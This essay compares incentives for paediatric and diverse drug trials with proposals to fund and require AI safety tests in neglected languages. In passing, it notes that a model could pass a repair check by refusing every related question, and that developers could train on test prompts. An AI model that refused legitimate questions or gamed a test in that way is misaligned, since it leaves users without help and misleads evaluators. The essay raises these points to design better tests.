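The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) counted 425 label changes between July 1998 and October 2011. The FDA attributed 54 per cent to the requirement, 35 per cent to the reward and the rest to both. Nearly a tenth of the changes involved no new study of children. The reward produced most of the early changes, and the requirement has produced most of them since 2005. More than 900 drugs had new information about children on their labels by the time of the FDA's report to Congress on the years up to 2020, *Best Pharmaceuticals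 for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*.

Companies did almost nothing when the FDA only encouraged studies, but ran hundreds once it could reward or require them. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, but the timing is persuasive evidence that the new powers caused the increase.

### What the children's studies found

Li and colleagues looked at the 59 drugs whose makers submitted studies from 2002 to 2004, after 137 trials with almost 23,000 children. For 20 of the drugs, about a third, the new label corrected the dose (five drugs), added new safety information (nine) or reported that the drug didn't work in children (twelve). Some drugs were in more than one group. Li and colleagues infer that doctors who prescribed these 59 drugs before 2002 were making a mistake 34 per cent of the time, but that assumes they prescribed all of them equally often.

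The results were also mixed over a longer period. U.S. Pharmacist reports that 189 drugs earned the reward from 1998 to 2012. The FDA approved a new or wider use in children for 108 of them, and the studies failed to establish that 78 of the 189 worked.

Some of those 78 may work after all. The Institute of Medicine cites an analysis of blood pressure drugs in which the failed trials had compared doses too similar to tell apart, while the successful ones had used very different doses. A company gets the same reward whether the trial succeeds or fails, so it has little financial reason to insist on a better design. The quality of the study therefore depends on how carefully the FDA writes the request. These requests became more specific over time.

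The FDA's advisers recommended a prominent warning about suicidal thoughts for certain antidepressants, on evidence that came mostly from studies done for the reward. It took many trials together to provide that evidence, and companies had funded most of them, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. One of the drugs that Li and colleagues examined in detail now carries the warning on its label. It had gone through eight trials in children and adolescents, which didn't show that it worked for depression or anxiety.

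For years the FDA usually left a drug's failure in children off the label, so doctors didn't always hear about it. Researchers found the antifungal drug fluconazole no better than an older treatment for children with scalp ringworm, but in 2012 the label still didn't mention this. In 2007 Congress required study results to go on the label whether or not they favoured the drug, and required the FDA to publish its reviews of the studies.

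Drug labels still have large gaps in their information on children. The FDA says this information usually reaches a label about six years after the drug is first approved. Only 22 labels were updated with information on newborns in the five years to 2020. Most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the requirement to study drugs in children, and the FDA has suggested that Congress end the exemption. MDedge describes a study from after 2012 in which about half of all labels still lacked enough information on children. An earlier study found that three-quarters lacked it, so labels have improved if the two studies used similar standards.

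### What the reward cost

A company's gain from the six months is roughly

½ × yearly sales × profit margin × (1 − tax rate) − cost of the studies after tax

Li and colleagues assumed a 50 per cent margin and a 30 per cent tax rate, so each $100 of yearly sales adds $17.50. They applied this to nine drugs, adjusting for the years a company waits for the money. The table shows five of the nine.

| Drug studied for | Yearly sales after discounts | Cost of studies after tax | Company's net gain |
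|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | $28 million | $13 million | −$9 million |
| High blood pressure | $302 million | $10 million | $41 million |
| Attention deficit disorder | $602 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Depression and anxiety | $2,147 million | $35 million | $242 million |
| Acid reflux | $3,811 million | $7 million | $508 million |

The reward for testing a drug in children depends on the drug's total sales, not on how badly children need the study. At the median study cost of about $10 million, a company breaks even if the drug sells roughly $60 million a year. Companies therefore have little reason to study a cheap antibiotic, but would study a bestseller even if the reward were a small fraction of its current size. An audit reported in American Medical News' *Pediatric drugs get labeling changes* (2007) found that companies had accepted 173 of 214 study requests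 and had declined or not answered the rest, about a fifth.

Five of the nine drugs in the table sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22 per cent of all 59, so the table makes the scheme look more generous than it usually was. By the same formula, a drug with the median sales of the 59, $181 million, would have earned its maker about $18 million. Li and colleagues also did not count some costs, such as developing a liquid version for small children, or the chance that a study would uncover a risk that hurt sales to adults.

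Later estimates are higher. Sinha and colleagues examined 54 drugs that earned the reward from 2007 to 2012 and found a median trial cost of $36.4 million and a median net return of $176 million, according to a summary by France's cancer agency, the Institut national du cancer (2017). Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, found that studies of four cancer drugs cost an average of $39 million each and brought in $309 million each. A publicly supported research network ran nine of the twelve trials. The largest reward, $741 million, went to ruxolitinib, whose studies didn't lead the FDA to approve it for children. A negative finding can be just as useful to a doctor, but patients and insurers paid far more for this one than the research cost.

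*Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports that Sinha and colleagues suggested the government fund the studies directly or pay a fixed sum for each one. A fixed sum would make the antibiotic worth studying and end the overpayment for the reflux drug. However, someone would have to set the right sum and find the money in a public budget, whereas the cost of extra exclusivity is spread over drug bills. The United States already funds some studies of off-patent drugs, because extra exclusivity is worthless for them. That programme had led to new labels for ten drugs by 2020, eighteen years after it began.

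### The 1993 law on women and minorities

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, adopted a policy on including women in 1986. According to NIDA (2025), the NIH's institute on drug abuse, Congress wrote a stronger version into law in 1993 to make sure the agency enforced the policy. Researchers who want NIH money must include women and minorities unless they have a compelling reason not to. An application with an unacceptable plan for including them gets no money until the researchers fix the plan. Large late-stage trials must also plan to analyse whether the treatment works differently by sex, race or ethnicity.

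Geller, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, reviewed 142 NIH-funded trials published in leading journals in 2015. Women made up a median of 46 per cent of participants in the 107 trials open to both sexes, but only 26 per cent of those trials reported any outcome by sex or adjusted for sex in the analysis. Of all 142 trials, only 13.4 per cent analysed or reported outcomes by race or ethnicity. None of these figures had changed significantly since 2004.

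Even the 26 per cent is generous, because adjusting for sex doesn't show whether a drug works for women. The NIH tells researchers that adjustment generally isn't sufficient, and that they can compare effects by reporting them separately for each group. But some of the trials may have been too early or too small for the rule on analysis to apply.

The NHLBI, the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that every late-stage trial it funded from 2022 to 2024 had a plan to analyse groups separately. Geller and colleagues studied earlier trials, so comparing the two findings doesn't prove that researchers abandon their plans. A 2016 law requires new late-stage trials to post their results by sex and by race or ethnicity on a public register, so anyone could now compare the posted results with the plans.

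Headline enrolment figures can also make American recruitment of minorities look far more successful than it is. In 2024, members of minorities made up 60 per cent of the women and 53 per cent of the men in NHLBI studies. Two large studies in Nigeria and Uganda accounted for much of this, because the institute recorded most of their participants as "Black or African American". Within the United States, minorities made up 40 per cent of the women and 35 per cent of the men, both above the institute's benchmark of 30 per cent.

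It is hard to say how much of the enrolment the law caused. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* found that minorities were overrepresented in 363 NIH-funded trials in children, and credits NIH policy for this. *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials*, which wasn't limited to NIH-funded trials, found that many trials from 2008 to 2019 didn't report race at all and that women were still underrepresented. The difference is consistent with the law having helped, but the studies also cover different age groups.

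#### Why separate analysis is rare

A study that enrols only children produces a separate result for children automatically. The 1993 law put different groups into the same trial, so someone has to separate them afterwards, and the numbers are often too small. Suppose a trial is just large enough to detect that a drug works. To detect a difference between two groups as large as the drug's whole effect, it would need

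1 ÷ f + 1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as many participants, where f is the smaller group's share. If the groups are equal, the trial has to be four times as large. If one group makes up a tenth of participants, it has to be eleven times as large, and smaller differences need more people still.

Because of this, we can't expect every trial to settle the matter, but trials should still publish the figures so that other researchers can combine small groups from many trials, as they did with antidepressants. AI evaluators can enlarge a small group much more easily than doctors can, because they can add 1,000 prompts in a language without finding 1,000 patients.

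### Diversity plans for companies' trials

The 1993 law applies to NIH-supported research. In December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to give the FDA a diversity action plan for each late-stage trial. The plan must set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, as RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* explains.

The law requiring diversity action plans for clinical trials still stands, but the FDA has no authority to demand the plans until it publishes final guidance (AgencyIQ, *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*). Even then, the requirement will cover only trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after publication, according to JD Supra. The FDA missed its first deadline and published a draft in June 2024. After President Trump's executive order against diversity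 programmes in January 2025, it took the draft down without an announcement (AJMC, *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials*). A court then ordered the government to restore the page. In August 2026, 14 months after the deadline for a final version, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (FDA, 2024) was still a draft marked "Not for implementation". The page carried a notice saying that it "does not reflect reality".

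If the FDA had finished the guidance, it would mainly have affected enrolment. The draft named no penalty for a company that missed its goals, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Issues Long-Anticipated Draft Guidance on Diversity Action Plans*. The agency also told the trade publication Pink Sheet that it wouldn't run statistical tests on population subgroups, according to Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment*. A company could have met every goal without anyone learning whether its drug worked equally well for all the groups it had recruited.

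### HIV and cancer trials

Legal duties alone can't explain who joins a trial, because trials under the same laws recruit very different people. Alsan and colleagues, whose survey experiments showed that doctors and patients care who was in a trial, also compared HIV and cancer research. Both diseases have large, decades-old networks of publicly funded centres. The two public institutes funding them had similar budgets in 2021: $6.05 billion for the one that runs most HIV research and $6.54 billion for the cancer institute. Yet Black patients are well represented in HIV trials and poorly represented in cancer trials, relative to both their share of the population and their share of the disease burden.

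Alsan and colleagues credit two features of the HIV networks. The first is that people from the affected communities help plan the trials. AIDS activists demanded this in the 1980s and 1990s, and since 1990 the public HIV programme has required every trial to have a plan for community involvement. Researchers write this plan with a standing board of local people, who meet with them regularly and comment on the trial's design before recruitment starts. Some cancer centres have such boards, but the cancer institute doesn't require them.

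The other feature is the choice of sites. HIV trial sites are about 11 percentage points more likely than cancer sites to be at a safety-net hospital, one that treats many poor and uninsured patients. The white share of the population is 10.5 points higher around cancer sites than around HIV sites. A friendlier leaflet won't do much to raise Black enrollment if the trial recruits at a university hospital that few Black patients use.

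Money for recruitment mattered too. When the 1993 law requiring wider recruitment took effect, cancer researchers complained that they couldn't spend their grants on advertising, patients' expenses or staff to guide patients through a trial. The HIV networks' investment also helped others, since drug companies with no obligation to consult communities often did so to use the networks' contacts. Durvasula (2023), one of Alsan's co-authors, argues for targeted public investment of this kind.

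Two diseases are too few to show whether boards or safety-net hospitals raised enrolment, or which of them mattered more if both did. HIV also had a powerful activist movement, religious and political leaders who worked against stigma in Black communities, and a federal programme that helps patients pay for treatment. Any of these could have raised enrolment without boards or safety-net hospitals. Alsan and colleagues call HIV an outlier in many respects. Other researchers have found minorities underrepresented in HIV research too, so the success of HIV trials in enrolling them may depend on which trials one counts.

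Cancer trials also vary more than the comparison implies. Unger and colleagues compared 85 company trials with 273 trials run by SWOG, a publicly funded cancer network. Black patients were 2.9 per cent of participants in the company trials, 9 per cent in SWOG's and 12.1 per cent of Americans with cancer, according to Healio's *Racial disparities in cancer clinical trials* (2021). Alsan and colleagues compared diseases using the pivotal trials that support drug approvals, and companies run many of these, so part of the gap between HIV and cancer may reflect a difference between public and private trials. Unger says in a statement from SWOG that publicly funded trials reach beyond the major cancer centres into community clinics, which supports the argument about sites. The minority share of participants in publicly funded cancer trials also nearly doubled between 1999 and 2019, according to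 The Cancer Letter's *Participation by minority racial, ethnic groups in NCI-funded trials nearly doubles* (2020).

A better test would stay within one disease. Researchers could compare cancer centres that have community boards with similar centres that don't, or a funder could add boards and safety-net sites to randomly chosen trials. Someone who wants Hausa speakers to grade a chatbot's medical answers could run a similar test on a small scale by recruiting half through a university and half through local clinics, then comparing which failures each group reports.

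### Whether anyone decided differently

The laws on drug trials in children have the clearest record of changing decisions, because each new label is a decision by the regulator. It is much less certain whether doctors followed the labels. *New Clinical Information and Physician Prescribing* reports little evidence on how the new information affected prescriptions for children, even though the public had been paying for that information through higher drug prices for years.

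Alsan and colleagues found that when trials for a condition enrolled more Black participants, doctors also prescribed new drugs for that condition to Black patients more often. The pattern held when they left out HIV. But it is based on about ten conditions, and good access to hospitals could increase both trial enrolment and prescriptions.

Separate results for each sex changed a decision about the sleeping pill zolpidem, because regulators had both those results and the power to change the label. The 1993 law, even after Congress strengthened it in 2016, only requires researchers to post their results by group on a public register, where doctors have to look for them.

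## Attempts to pay for or require wider AI testing

By late 2026, AI developers and funders had often promised to test in more languages, but there were few rules like the American laws that reward or require drug studies in children. Under those laws a regulator specifies the study, while most AI schemes let the developer decide what to test.

### Promises by developers

India's technology minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at an international AI summit on 19 February 2026. Thirteen developers signed, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The signatories voluntarily promised to publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing across underrepresented languages and cultures.

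A company could keep both of these promises without running a safety test, although Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments". For example, a test of general knowledge in Marathi would count towards the second promise. The companies were already doing some of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of cultural knowledge in 12 languages, which the company released three months before the summit. Without a record of what each company had planned, nobody can tell how much the promise added.

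Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) points out that the minister gave no timetable or measure of success for the language tests and named no one to oversee them. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that the usage figures are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and that companies will probably describe their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing voluntary reporting scheme. Outsiders need the usage figures to calculate coverage gaps, but the promise is mainly about jobs and the economy, so companies may not break the figures down by language.

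The follow-up so far is mixed. Anthropic is building tests of Indian farming and legal tasks with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays local people for data work. Yet seven months after the summit, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 still gave a single combined rate for seven languages, of which only Hindi is native to India.

In September 2026, a larger group of sixty organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's foundation, set a broader goal that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underserved languages should be able to use AI in their own language. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) lists benchmarks as one of the group's four areas of work. The joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, includes a plan to "set benchmarks,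 and ensure model-makers use them", which goes further than the New Delhi promise if the group can enforce it. A secretariat will track what each member has promised, but the group hadn't settled its governance when Pollard (2026) reported on the launch in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*.

The Gates Foundation has also committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming, though this money isn't a budget for safety tests. Much of the wider effort goes into collecting data. Google, for example, is paying for more than 150,000 hours of recorded speech from every district in India. Better data should help ordinary users, but a model that is better at a language may also give more harmful answers in it, as Qwen3 did in Nigerian Pidgin compared with Yoruba. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests as a model improves in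 a language.

### Grants, networks and shared tests

The day after the New Delhi announcement, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The Asia Group counts 15 institutions. According to dig.watch, they planned five projects for the first year:

- Tests in several languages, built with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project.
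- A classification of gender-related harms, for use in a database of incidents.
- Guidance for governments that buy AI.
- Better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs in poorer countries.
- An assessment of how well language models serve doctors and other health workers.

Several speakers at the launch doubted that such work could grow fast enough. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whose centre helped found the network, warned that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Masakhane's African language hub works on 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages.

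The Global Center on AI Governance is setting up a separate African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town, according to its *GCG Annual Report* (2026). A multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry is funding the work.

India already has large tests to build on. For *PARIKSHA*, researchers collected 90,000 human judgements of 29 models in 10 Indian languages, or about 310 for each model in each language if spread evenly. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, covers 11 languages and drew on the communities that use the models. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, by Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), reports that community health workers told the designers which terms people use and how long an answer they want. India's government has also launched BODH, a platform for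 checking medical AI on health data without exposing patients' records.

Karya has paid more than $3.2 million in wages across all its data work. Its clients include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it knows how developers work but also depends partly on the companies whose models it helps to test.

The Agency Fund, a charity that pays for and helps run development projects, runs an accelerator with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The accelerator gives eight non-profits money and technical help to build AI services. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* uses a nutrition chatbot to explain the testing method. The builders first check that the chatbot is safe, scientifically sound and in regular use, and only then test whether it improves people's diets. The Agency Fund has published the lessons in a handbook. The accelerator covers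 only eight services, but this kind of testing can find failures caused by a clinic's own instructions or its patients' habits, which a developer's general test would miss.

MLCommons, a consortium that supplied some prompts for the joint government test, released its AILuminate safety test in English in December 2024 and in French in February 2025, then began work on Chinese and Hindi versions. All four languages have hundreds of millions of speakers. Shared tests seem to spread first to languages with many users and strong institutions, as the economic models predict.

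### What the law requires

New York City has one of the few AI laws that require separate results for different groups. Since 2023, employers there that use certain software to screen job applicants have had to get a yearly independent audit that reports selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the missing audits don't prove that anyone broke it.

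The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering language. For high-risk uses such as hiring, it calls for test data that represent the people a system is meant for and suit the place where they will use it. A hiring tool for Finland would presumably need tests in Finnish. However, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these high-risk rules, and general chatbots mostly fall outside them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires independent assessments in some cases, but the Code is mainly concerned with large-scale risks.

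China's standard for public chatbots calls for at least 2,000 test questions, along with separate lists to check whether chatbots refuse too rarely or too often. Because these chatbots serve people in China, developers in practice have to test them in Chinese. A government that controls access to a large market can get products tested in its own language, but Malawi's government has far less leverage to do so.

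None of these rules requires developers to publish safety scores by language. Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies have signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits, and the White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Even a binding accord would do little for Tagalog speakers unless it required auditors to test in Tagalog.

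### Proposals for funding and building tests

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay independent assessors. They cite as a warning Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, which also earned millions in consulting fees from it, overlooked signs of fraud. Under their plan, each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their 2025 figures. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies.

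The plan would reduce conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't necessarily widen coverage, because Koivula and Tlaie are mainly worried about severe risks and national security. If five companies each paid $30 million and the fund reserved 5 per cent for neglected languages, the reserve would be $7.5 million, enough for 37 tests at a hypothetical price of $200,000 each. Without a reserve, the assessors might spend everything on weapons and cyber tests in English.

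*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford, sets out four options for who builds a test: a government can build it, work with a contractor, give a grant to a third party, or leave the job to an AI company. The scheme applies nine criteria in two steps to find builders who are both capable and suitable. For a test of pregnancy advice in Hausa, a grant to midwives and a local university looks like the best choice, because the model's developer has a conflict of interest and a government AI institute may have no Hausa speakers. A test of advice on biological weapons needs secrecy and security clearances, which favours a government and its contractors. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accrediting evaluators and introducing them to AI companies, which could help a small team in Kano get access to a new model.

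*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, by Dias, sets out a five-part plan for developing economies: choose what to test from a national assessment of risks, choose suitable methods, build skills and secure funding, set criteria, and cooperate with other countries. Dias wrote it for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. The plan draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Starting with national risks would produce different tests in different places. Fraud would rank high in Southeast Asia, for example, while Pacific island nations care more about environmental damage and control over indigenous data.

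Dias also explains why adapting a test takes so long. A common bias test doesn't cover caste, so a team in India had to check its questions by hand and change, remove or add some. People then checked that the questions made sense in India. Before it could test a model, the team also had the questions machine-translated into seven languages, had people correct the translations, and devised new scores. Access to a commercial model can then cost thousands of dollars.

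#### Buying on condition of a test

Governments of low- and middle-income countries spend about $5.4 trillion a year on goods and services, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. AI is still a small part of this. If AI made up 0.1 per cent of that spending, and buyers spent 1 per cent of the value of their AI contracts on testing (both percentages are invented), they would spend $54 million a year on testing, about as much as one of the largest companies would pay into Koivula and Tlaie's fund.

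The right terms for a government contract depend on whether the product exists and whether any company wants to build it. If the product exists, the government can ask for test results in the languages its citizens use. If a company has yet to build it, the government has to judge the company's skills instead, and could hold back part of the payment until the product passes testing. A health ministry could, for instance, withhold a fifth of the price of a helpline until local midwives had checked it. If no company is interested, the government can offer a prize for the best score on a shared test.

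Such a contract makes failure more expensive for the developer. But a small country that asks for too much may get no bids, and its officials may not know what to ask for. Several countries could agree on one set of terms and buy together, as Gavi does with vaccines for many countries.

### Medical mechanisms applied to AI

The table matches the main medical schemes with possible versions for AI.

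| Medical scheme | What the AI version would pay for or require | Who would verify it | What people could game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product development partnership | Grants to build and maintain tests in neglected languages | The funder, with outside speakers and subject experts | Teams choose the easiest languages or write easy prompts |
| Orphan drug tax credit | Part of a developer's cost of testing small languages | Tax officials and an independent auditor | Companies relabel existing work or split a large language into dialects |
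| Six extra months of sales after children's studies | A commercial benefit for completing a requested test, whatever the result | A regulator that wrote the request | Developers design weak tests, and bestselling models earn far too much |
| Priority review voucher | Faster government review of another product | The agency that reviews it | Companies claim vouchers for models they had already tested |
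| Advance market commitment | A promise to buy a service that passes a native-authored test | Health or education ministries and independent graders | Developers train the model on the test |
| Required children's studies | Safety results by language as a condition of sale | A regulator with access to the raw answers | Developers run a handful of prompts or seek waivers |
| US rules on women and minorities in publicly funded trials | Research grants only for teams that report results by group | The funder, after publication | Teams include a group but never report its results |
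| Community boards in HIV research | Pay for local people who help to choose and design tests | The board, in a public statement | Companies appoint friendly members or ignore their advice |

The reward for children's studies would probably transfer best to AI testing, because it pays for studies even when the results are unfavorable. A fixed payment would be better than one that depends on sales, though.

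### A reward for failures that get repaired

Suppose a fund wants to improve the pregnancy advice that one AI model gives in Hausa (all numbers here are invented). Midwives and other Hausa speakers write a test, which costs $100,000. Independent reviewers approve its quality, and the fund covers the full cost, whatever the results. The fund also pays the team $20,000 for each new class of failure that the reviewers confirm, and another $10,000 if the developer fixes it within 90 days.

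| Result | Payment for the test | Payment for failures found | Payment for repairs | Team receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Three failures, none repaired | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| Three failures, two repaired | $100,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |

The fund could instead pay only for repairs, at $60,000 per failure repaired. If the team expected two repairs, the $120,000 would cover its costs, but midwives are unlikely to have $100,000 to risk on a developer's cooperation. Paying for the test itself also means that the team isn't ruined if it finds no failures. The payment for repairs is the smallest because the team can write a clear report and answer the developer's questions, but can't repair the model itself.

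To check a repair, the team writes 200 new prompts that the developer hasn't seen. If the model failed on 20 per cent of similar prompts in the first test, the fund might count it as repaired when it fails on at most 10 of the 200 new ones. A model that still failed 10 per cent of the time would pass by luck about once in a hundred tests. The fund also needs to send harmless questions on the same subject, because otherwise the developer could pass by making the model refuse every question about bleeding in pregnancy.

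Suppose each of the two repaired failures would have hurt 1,000 women a year, at a cost of $400 each. The repairs would prevent $800,000 of harm in the first year. The fund has spent $210,000, including $30,000 for reviewers. If there was a 50% chance that the developer would have found and repaired both anyway, the expected benefit is still $400,000, nearly twice what the fund spent.

The team might try to earn more by reporting one failure as several. The fund can decide how many to count after the developer repairs the model, since failures that disappear with the same repair probably share a cause. The fund shouldn't pay the developer for repairs, because that would reward companies for releasing faulty models.

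### Objections and replies

Published prompts can leak into training data, which *PARIKSHA* names as an obstacle to fair testing. MLCommons withholds its official test prompts for this reason. Even withheld prompts reach the developer when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but writing new prompts for each important decision is safer. Simple prompts are cheap to write, but prompts that require midwives' time cost more.

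Test results also go out of date as developers replace their models, sometimes within months. A funder can pay for repeat tests as well as the first one. The Center for Global Development asks whether benchmarks are too volatile to use in contracts and whether buyers should instead reward companies for building the capacity to keep improving. But buyers would struggle to verify that capacity, whereas they can rerun a test.

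A harder problem is that the developer can ignore the result, as Facebook largely did with early warnings about Myanmar. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish their test results and tell the communities involved what they have repaired. The fund could add pressure by setting a deadline after which it publishes unrepaired failures, and a government could refuse to buy the model. A written warning might also help an injured user argue in court that the company was careless. Even if the developer does nothing, a clinic that knows about the failure can choose another model or send questions about pregnancy to a nurse.

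Finally, a team could collect the reward by translating an English test, which could miss local harms. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in many Western countries. A health test translated from English might include none of the questions that Indian patients have about it. A fund could require local doctors and patients to list the likely harms before anyone writes a prompt, but a team could still copy most of its questions from elsewhere. The fund could therefore run a translated test first, which is cheap, and pay only for failures that it missed.
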